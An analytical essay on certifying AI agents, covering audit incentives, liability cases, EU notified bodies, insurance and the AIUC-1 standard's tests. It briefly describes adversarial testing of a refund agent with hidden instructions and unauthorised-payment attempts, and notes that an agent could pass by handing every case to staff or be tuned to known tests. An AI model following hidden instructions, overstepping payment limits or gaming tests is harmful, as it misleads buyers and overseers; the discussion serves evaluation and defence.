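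A regulator may have legal powers but lack the staff to use them. Utah can set any conditions for its prescription pilot, yet the pilot's first published results came from reviews by Doctronic's own doctors. An insurer has the most direct reason to judge an agent correctly, because it pays for some of the mistakes. AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard, builds on this idea.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

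The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in India. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential for pollution have had to hire a private auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. An auditor who files false reports can lose their certification. Factories paid about $480 for an audit on average, but taking and analysing the samples properly cost around $800 at a typical textile factory, so many auditors evidently weren't taking them all.

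Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the regulator. They took 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for two years of reformed audits, in 2009 and 2010. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept it.
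- Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central fund, whatever they reported.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these repeat checks. The more accurate half of the auditors received $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter $700.

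The other factories went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated some of those readings too, which showed how honest the ordinary system was:

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
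| Dust readings just below the limit in repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat checks. Auditors seem to have picked numbers just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, to show compliance without looking suspiciously good.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution where the reform applied. The reform therefore probably did not just attract more honest firms, and a certifier's honesty seems to depend a good deal on its contract.

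Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at all the factories they could reach. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, mainly because of cleaner waste water. The fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. For scale, one standard deviation of a common measure of organic waste in water was almost seven times the legal limit. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping their readings reduces it to 0.11.

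Accurate reports hardly changed the share of readings within the legal limits. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, against whom the regulator was most likely to act. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly above.

Duflo and colleagues applied all four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began receiving bonuses for accuracy, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but that comparison wasn't randomized. They tentatively estimate a cost of about $1,300 per factory and benefits of $7,300. The two-year study may also have been too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding.

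### The same reform for agents

A scheme for agents could copy most of this. Suppliers would pay into a fund, which would pick a certifier at random from an accredited list and pay it a fixed fee. A second certifier would repeat one in five sets of tests, which would add about 20% to the cost of testing.

Suppose a certifier can earn $20,000 in future business by falsifying a result, and there is a 20% chance that a repeat check exposes it. Cheating pays unless getting caught costs more than $100,000. Losing its place on the list would probably cost the certifier that much, but a small fine wouldn't. If it falsifies ten certificates, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be checked.

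Repeat checks are harder to interpret for AI agents than for chimney emissions. In Gujarat, the auditors and the engineering colleges that rechecked their work used the same standard procedures. But testers in Singapore and South Korea got very different success rates for the same model on the same scenarios, although neither had any reason to cheat. Certifiers would need a shared test environment before anyone could penalise them for a discrepancy. Results also vary by chance. If an agent makes wrong decisions in 0.5% of conversations, one honest certifier could easily find two in a sample of 1,000 while another finds nine, so a bonus for accuracy should be based on many certificates together.

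The larger obstacle is that no law makes the refund agent's supplier get a certificate, so it can avoid a strict scheme by choosing a lenient one. Even in Gujarat, which could order its factories to submit audits, about three in ten didn't. CDEI found in its comparison of sectors that some companies seek certification because of their values or brand, others need a commercial reason, and the least interested may need rules imposed on them. For shop agents, the commercial reason could come from an online marketplace or an insurer that accepts certificates only from certifiers drawn by lot.

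### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had certified that the implants met safety rules. According to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015), TÜV maintained that it was required to inspect only the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves.

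PIP went bankrupt and couldn't compensate anyone, so women sued its certifier, TÜV, AP reports. A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013. An appeal court cleared it in 2015 and told the women to pay back their compensation, but France's highest court overturned that ruling in 2018. German courts had rejected every such claim by the time one case reached the country's Federal Court of Justice, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

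Elisabeth Schmitt brought that case after having her implants removed, claiming €40,000 from TÜV. The German judges asked the EU's Court of Justice what European law required of a certifier. It answered in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine the manufacturer's business records, as Irish Legal News' *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity* explains. But a certifier had to act if it had evidence that a device might break the rules. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, add that the court saw the certifier's role as protecting patients, but left national courts to decide whether patients could claim damages.

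French courts then had to decide what TÜV should have noticed. An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence ruled in February 2021 that PIP had obviously bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made. According to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021), the court awarded €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women, or roughly €40 million. A Paris appeal court also found TÜV negligent that May. In *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, TÜV Rheinland stresses that the court dismissed many of the claims, that it held the company responsible only from September 2006, and that another French appeal court had decided differently.

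France's highest court has since accepted that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced visits, or visits prompted by the facts, that might have exposed the defect. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two such decisions, both from 2024, fourteen years after the authorities discovered the fraud. Damages that arrive so late do little to deter the managers who signed the certificate.

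The comparison between gel and implants has a close equivalent for agents. A supplier might have an expensive model certified and then run most conversations on a cheaper one. The certifier could check for this by comparing the model provider's invoices with the number of conversations, which takes an afternoon and doesn't depend on the supplier's account of what it runs.

The software business has also faced accusations of empty audits. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 reports and sending customers to auditors who approved the reports without proper checks. Delve denied this and said independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. The accusations alone don't establish that any report was false. IANS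 Research points out that if certificates turn out to be flawed, the companies that relied on them may face the legal consequences.

### When European law requires an outside body

The EU's AI Act requires an outside assessor for fewer systems than one might expect. The dates are those in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July:

| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
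|---|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration, justice, critical infrastructure | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition, if the provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or an outside body, as the provider prefers | 2 December 2027 |
| Other biometrics | An outside body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and some other regulated products | Whoever the law for that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

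Software that ranks job applicants therefore needs no outside assessment, however many people it ranks. The provider itself checks its quality management system, the technical documents and whether the development process matches those documents. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so it needs none of these checks.

The outside assessors are called notified bodies, because national authorities notify the European Commission that they have approved them. They must be independent of the provider and its competitors, and may not offer consultancy that conflicts with that independence. Under the European Commission's *Article 31*, they must also carry liability insurance unless the state takes on the liability. Providers can generally choose their notified body. They may not apply to two at once, but they can still shop around for one with a reputation for leniency, a practice that corrupted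 the audits in Gujarat. Providers don't have this choice for biometric systems intended for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which a public authority assesses.

A notified body starts from the provider's documents and test results. The European Commission's *Annex VII* lets it get full access to the training and test data where relevant and demand further tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run its own. It may examine the trained model only if every other reasonable method has failed. This is closer to auditing an organisation than to running the tens of thousands of conversations needed to check the refund agent's limit on serious failures, though the body has the power to order such tests.

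The 2026 regulation also lists the types of AI that a body can seek approval to assess, including "Agentic AI" under emerging technologies. A separate category makes sense because a body competent to assess image recognition may know little about agents. Bodies already approved for medical devices and similar products may assess the AI in them for now, but must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. The Commission will itself be responsible for some assessments, mainly when one company has developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

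Self-assessment is easier to defend while there are few qualified assessors, and authorities can still investigate a system after its release. The Commission can later extend outside assessment to the other areas, but in deciding whether to do so it must consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies. The Gujarat results are a reason for caution about both routes, because a paid auditor chosen by the client may add little to the client's own claims.

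### Who takes the place of the professional

The refund agent, unlike a doctor, has no licence or livelihood to lose, so the penalty has to fall on the people who can prevent the next failure. They work in at least three companies: the shop that wrote the returns policy, the supplier that wrote the agent's instructions and connected its tools, and the developer that trained the model. If the agent refunds a stranger because the supplier gave it an unprotected payment tool, the fine should fall on the supplier rather than the shop, because the supplier can fix the tool.

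Contracts often shift the loss to whoever has the least bargaining power. Doctronic's terms of service, for example, set a low limit on most claims. For high-risk systems, European law requires the provider and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, and the 2026 regulation adds fines for breaking this rule. Without such access, a provider may be unable to find out who was at fault for a failure.

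Withdrawing an agent's certificate is the nearest equivalent to striking off a doctor. If 300 shops each pay the supplier $1,000 a month and stop during a suspension, a three-month suspension costs the supplier $900,000, which should be enough to get its managers' attention. But the more widely people use an agent, the more reluctant a certifier will be to suspend it. Suspending one clerk leaves colleagues with 50 more cases a day, whereas replacing a suspended agent that handles a million a day would take 20,000 extra clerks. Smaller penalties, such as fines or the loss of permission to make payments, are therefore more credible than the threat of complete withdrawal.

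### Insurance as an incentive

The case for insurance is that it turns a vague future risk into a yearly bill. Suppose the refund agent is at its limit of three serious failures a month, and each costs the shop $2,000. The insurer expects claims of $72,000 a year and charges somewhat more. If a better payment block would halve the failures, the insurer could cut the premium by $30,000 and still gain. A supplier or shop that can install the block for $10,000 then has a good reason to do so without waiting for a regulator or a lawsuit. The insurer also has a reason to test carefully, because it loses money if it underestimates the failure rate.

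Relying on insurers works best for frequent, moderate losses, because insurers have little data on rare disasters. If an insurer has covered 50 agents for two years without a major claim, the zero-failure formula still gives an upper bound of 3% on the risk per agent per year. For a loss of $10 million, the fair annual premium per agent could be anything from almost nothing to $300,000. Past claims are also a poor guide to new configurations. If the insurer can't tell good agents from bad ones, it has to charge both about the same, which removes the reward for being careful.

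Shared faults make the problem worse. Suppose an insurer covers 300 shops, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. If the losses are independent, it pays about three claims a year and almost never more than ten. If all 300 shops use the same agent and one fault hits them together, the average annual cost is the same, but in one year in a hundred the insurer owes $300 million. An insurer would limit its cover or exclude such events, so someone else would bear the largest losses.

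Insurance can also make the insured careless. A shop that gets every dollar back has little reason to watch the AI agent, so insurers usually make the insured bear part of each loss.

The most serious weakness is that liability insurance pays only what the client legally owes, which can be far less than the harm to people outside the contract. Suppose the agent reveals a customer's address to an abusive former partner, causing $50,000 of harm. If only one victim in ten can trace the leak and win in court, each leak costs the insurer $5,000 on average, and neither the insurer nor the supplier has a financial reason to spend more than that on preventing it. A customer who was wrongly refused $40 and gave up doesn't appear in the claims data.

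A small company can also cause more damage than it can pay for, as happened with PIP's implants. If a supplier has $2 million in assets and $10 million in cover, and its agent causes $100 million in damage, the victims bear the remaining $88 million. The state can require higher cover, as the Cicero Institute's bill would for medical AI, and can make it easier for victims to prove their claims. It can also require suppliers to report failures that nobody has claimed for, which would give insurers better data and show regulators harm that premiums don't reflect.

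## Judging a certificate in use: the AIUC-1 standard

In July 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up that also sells insurance for AI agents, launched AIUC-1, a standard for certifying them. Each certificate covers a specific agent, and the supplier has to pass an audit and tests of how the agent behaves. An AIUC-1 certificate is therefore much closer to what the shop needs for its refund agent than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers only a company's management system.

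### Six areas and 51 requirements

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. The release of 15 July 2026 appears in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. It has 51 requirements, and six of these call for tests by outsiders:

| Area | Requirements | Outside tests | Example of a requirement |
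|---|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | 0 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | 1 | Have outsiders attack the agent, for example with hidden instructions |
| Safety | 12 | 3 | Prevent offensive, deceptive or off-topic answers |
| Reliability | 4 | 2 | Stop the agent from inventing facts or misusing its tools |
| Accountability | 15 | 0 | Write a plan for failures and name who approves changes |
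| Society | 2 | 0 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

Each requirement has one or more controls, the specific measures that an auditor checks. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls, 65 mandatory and 65 optional. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice-software company whose agents hold the certificate. Not every requirement applies to every agent, because a voice agent has different risks from one that writes code.

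Some of the requirements that AIUC's filing treats as optional matter a great deal for refunds. They include monitoring the agent across all its risk categories, flagging high-risk outputs for a person, and letting users stop or redirect the agent. Human approval for sensitive actions is also a supplemental control. Two refund agents could therefore hold the same certificate even though only one asks staff before making a large payment.

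### What testers and auditors look at

The six outside tests cover attacks on the agent, harmful answers, answers outside its scope, invented facts, misuse of tools, and other risks the supplier has listed. Testers must repeat them at least every three months.

AIUC uses a refund agent to illustrate how tests and audits complement each other. The risk is that the agent attempts an unauthorised refund or calls the wrong payment tool. The evidence includes the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the limits on transactions and the records of past tool calls. Testers then try to get the agent to take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its scope.

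This combination is sensible because an auditor can inspect a payment block directly. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits agents against the standard, says auditors have to review the code, configuration and logs of the system in use.

At least a dozen requirements, however, rest mainly on documents. The supplier needs separate plans for security breaches, harmful answers and invented facts, as well as a list of risks, an acceptable use policy and a record of where it processes data. A plan for telling customers about a leaked address is useful, but it doesn't show how often the agent leaks one. The main evidence for the two requirements on society is the model developer's own test results, so for these the certificate relies on a claim by a company with an interest in the outcome.

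None of the six tests directly measures whether the agent does its job. An agent that handed every case to staff could do very well in all six. The supplier can choose whether to include wrongly refused refunds in its own list of risks, and if it does, outside testers must cover them. The requirements and controls in the July release also don't set a maximum failure rate, such as the 0.5% for wrong decisions in the shop's claim. In AIUC's refund example, the report records the acceptance criteria, the findings and the remaining risk, and the institution that uses the agent decides whether to accept that risk.

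### From gap assessment to certificate

Limebear describes four stages, which typically take four to eight weeks in total:

1. **Gap assessment.** The supplier signs a contract and settles the scope, and its policies, documents and safeguards are compared with the standard.
2. **Remediation.** The supplier closes the gaps.
3. **Technical evaluation.** AIUC attacks the production system, looking for invented facts, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and other failures.
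4. **Certification audit.** An outside auditor evaluates the evidence.

AIUC seems to make the final decision on whether to issue the certificate. It states in its filing that it issues the certificate after reviewing the auditor's material, and Schellman, the first accredited auditor, describes the same division of work. According to Limebear, however, the auditor makes the decision.

The second stage raises a question about AIUC's independence. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's team helps suppliers close their gaps, which auditors of management systems are not allowed to do. AIUC would then be judging its own advice when it tests the safeguards.

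The certificate is valid for 12 months, with the quarterly tests during that time and a new audit at the end. When the supplier changes the agent, the supplier must run its own tests and have a named person approve the change. The standard gives a 10% shift in test performance as an example of a change that needs approval. That threshold would be far too coarse for a refund agent. If the share of correct decisions fell from 99.5% to 99%, wrong decisions would double, but performance would have shifted by only about half a percent.

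A company that builds its agent on a certified platform can reuse part of the platform's certification work. ElevenLabs says its customers start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property website, got its own voice agent certified in four weeks, and setting up the tests took less than two hours of engineering time. Reusing evidence about encryption or data storage is reasonable, since these are the same for every customer of the platform. But the instructions and tools that a customer adds can cause new mistakes.

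### Auditors, certified companies and the accountants' institute

The market has grown quickly. Besides Schellman, Sensiba (2026) names Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors, and reports that it received full accreditation itself on 4 November. BSI also takes part. Its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes BSI's role as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls, which leaves testing the agent to AIUC. On the same page, BSI advertises its accreditation by three national bodies, but that accreditation is for ISO/IEC 42001, whereas AIUC itself accredits the auditors for AIUC-1.

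Certified companies often announce that they are the first of their kind. ElevenLabs was the first voice company to be certified. In August 2026, the American member firm of KPMG became the first of the four largest accounting firms to earn a certificate, for its aIQ Capture platform. KPMG (2026) also names Fin, Harvey, Cursor and Lovable as certified companies. *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November BlackLine called itself the first "agentic financial operations platform" to be certified.

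The Cloud Security Alliance listed the standard in June 2026, but it had helped to develop AIUC-1, so the listing is better evidence of the standard's visibility than of its quality. A partnership with the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which devised the SOC 2 report, could matter more. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two organisations announced a joint certification in October and call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents. The certification is still in a pilot phase and should launch fully in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The AICPA has long experience of setting rules for auditors, which AIUC lacks, but how much control it will have over the tests won't be clear until the pilot has progressed.

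All this suggests that suppliers expect buyers to ask for the certificate. It doesn't show that certified agents fail less often. If they do, the reason may be that careful suppliers are more likely to apply, as safer workplaces were in Denmark.

### What 5,835 tests can show

ElevenLabs reports that its agents underwent 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories. KPMG reports more than 900 tests of aIQ Capture, including tests for invented facts, high-risk subjects, unsafe content and hidden instructions. Neither company gives the number of failures.

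In the best case, both agents passed every test, and the tests were independent and representative of real use. The zero-failure formula would then give these upper bounds on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

3 ÷ 5,835 ≈ 0.05%

3 ÷ 900 ≈ 0.33%

Each of these conditions makes a large difference:

| Assumption | ElevenLabs (5,835 tests) | KPMG (900 tests) |
|---|---|---|
| No failures, all tests independent | 0.05% | 0.33% |
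| No failures, but groups of ten similar tests with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.28% | 1.8% |
| No failures, bound for a single category out of 14 equal ones | 0.72% | 4.6% |
| 1% of tests failed, all tests independent | 1.2% | 1.7% |

The groups of ten, the correlation, the equal categories and the failures are invented, and KPMG doesn't say how many categories it had. But Limebear writes that AIUC models each simulation on a real incident, so thousands of simulations probably include many similar tests based on the same incident.

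The tests have to be divided by category because a test of one risk is little evidence about another. A shop that worries about payments to strangers learns almost nothing from 400 attempts to make the agent swear. If ElevenLabs' tests were split equally among 14 categories, about 417 would cover each risk, far fewer than the almost 30,000 needed to check the shop's limit on serious failures.

The last condition, representativeness, is the hardest to meet. The technical evaluation consists of attacks, so neither the failure rate nor its upper bound carries over to ordinary customers. Attacks are harder than ordinary requests, so an agent that withstands them may plausibly do even better in normal use, but only on the kinds of failure the attacks test. For example, an agent that keeps addresses secret from a determined attacker will probably not reveal them to someone asking about boots. An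 agent that resists every hidden instruction could still misunderstand the gift-card rule, because no attack tests whether it understands that rule.

The number of tests is therefore a poor guide to the strength of a certificate. Supporting the 0.5% limit on wrong decisions takes 598 randomly sampled real requests to the refund agent, all handled correctly. KPMG ran 900 tests, but they were attacks rather than a random sample of real requests, so even ten times as many could not support the limit.

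Repairs between tests can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose an agent fails 60 of its 5,835 tests, the supplier writes a new instruction for each failure, and the agent then passes all 60. The final record shows no failures, but the supplier had prepared the agent for those 60 tests. Only new attacks of the same kinds would show whether the repairs work more generally.

The size of a normal evaluation is unclear. Schellman reports thousands of adversarial scenarios and Sensiba thousands of adversarial prompts, while KPMG reports just over 900 tests. These figures may be consistent if one test consists of several prompts.

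The public can read the requirements, the names of many certified companies and, in some cases, how many tests were run. The results that would let a buyer judge an agent are in the audit report, which goes to the supplier. Limebear says the process produces pass and fail rates for each risk category, so the supplier should be able to show buyers those rates. AIUC has good reasons to keep the attacks private, since fraudsters could copy them and suppliers could train their agents to pass. Publishing how many attacks succeeded in each category would carry much less risk.

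### One company in four roles

Lenny Zeltser makes three criticisms in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. He is a cybersecurity executive who has also written about earlier certificates and audit reports, including SOC 2.

His first criticism is that the supplier picks the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the supplier decides what counts as one and which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. In its filing, AIUC proposes a definition to the Financial Stability Board, along with a broader term for the whole system of models, instructions, tools and permissions. But a definition wouldn't stop a supplier from certifying the refund agent without its payment tool and then selling it with that tool. Applicants choose the scope in most certification schemes, and this causes harm when buyers don't see what the scope is. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, a guide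 from the maker of a certified customer-service agent, tells buyers that the certificate covers a specific system or product.

Zeltser also objects that the supplier picks the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and he thinks that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is a good reason to take this objection seriously. AIUC-1 is partly protected because AIUC does the technical testing whichever auditor the supplier picks. A supplier can still look for an auditor who will review its documents leniently, but this won't make the simulated attacks any easier.

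The criticism Zeltser considers most important is that AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. He cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. He compares the arrangement with that of credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave many of them inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

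AIUC's founders reply, in Zeltser's account, that the insurance gives AIUC the opposite incentive, because it would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This incentive is real, and ordinary certifiers don't have it. Its strength depends on the amounts. Suppose AIUC could earn $50,000 a year from certifying and insuring a doubtful agent with a 2% chance per year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, so AIUC would still profit from certifying it. With a 10% chance, the expected loss is $100,000 and AIUC should refuse. But underwriting firms often pass much of the risk to other insurers. If AIUC kept only a quarter of it, its expected loss would fall to $25,000, and it would profit from certifying even this agent.

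The incentive is also limited to insured losses, so it does nothing if the supplier takes the certificate without the insurance.

In its filing, AIUC discloses a commercial interest in outside assurance and states that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can create "correlated false confidence". This risk applies to AIUC-1 too, because if AIUC's attacks miss a weakness, they miss it in every agent the company certifies.

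Certified companies also have some influence over the standard. ElevenLabs contributes to the requirements for voice agents, which its own agents have to meet. But AIUC also has a consortium of more than 250 security leaders from large companies, many of which presumably buy agents and would suffer from a lax standard.

### How IEEE CertifAIEd differs

The engineers' association IEEE runs an older programme, CertifAIEd, which focuses more on ethics than on security. Trained assessors examine an AI system's transparency, accountability, privacy and algorithmic bias (systematic unfairness towards some groups). IEEE also certifies people to do these assessments. The programme covers AI systems in general, whereas AIUC wrote its standard for agents and tests them with attacks every quarter.

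AIUC-1 is more relevant than CertifAIEd to a shop worried about fraudsters and leaked addresses. CertifAIEd fits better if the shop is worried that its agent treats some customers unfairly, but the shop would still need failure rates for each customer group to know whether it does.

### What a buyer should ask

Zeltser advises buyers to treat an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that somebody tested controls specific to agents, and to check what lies behind it. For the shop, the questions would be:

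- Which model version, instructions, tools, data sources and permissions did AIUC and the auditor examine? If the payment tool wasn't among them, the certificate is little help with payments.
- Which optional requirements did the supplier adopt? The shop would want monitoring and staff approval for large refunds.
- How many tests did the agent fail in each category, and how serious were the failures? After repairs, did it face new attacks or only the old ones?
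- How many different scenarios did the tests contain, how often did the testers repeat each one, and who or what graded the results?
- How often does the agent get ordinary requests wrong, including refunds that it should have paid?
- When was the last quarterly test, what were the results, and what has the supplier changed since? Would AIUC suspend the certificate after a bad result?
- Which requirements did the supplier meet with documents alone, or with the model developer's own tests? Zeltser recommends looking closely at the safety and society areas.
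- Who chose and paid the auditor, and did AIUC advise the supplier on how to close its gaps?
- Whom does the insurance pay, up to what amount, and what does it exclude? How much of a claim would AIUC bear itself?
- Does the supplier also hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate? Zeltser suggests asking for both.

If the supplier has no figures for ordinary requests, the shop can produce them itself. It could draw 1,830 requests at random from its own logs and have simulated customers bring them to the agent. As in the change control plan, it would accept at most four wrong decisions. The conversations would cost $366 at 20 cents each, and people would need about 92 hours to read the results. This is a modest effort for a shop about to let the agent handle 30,000 requests a month.
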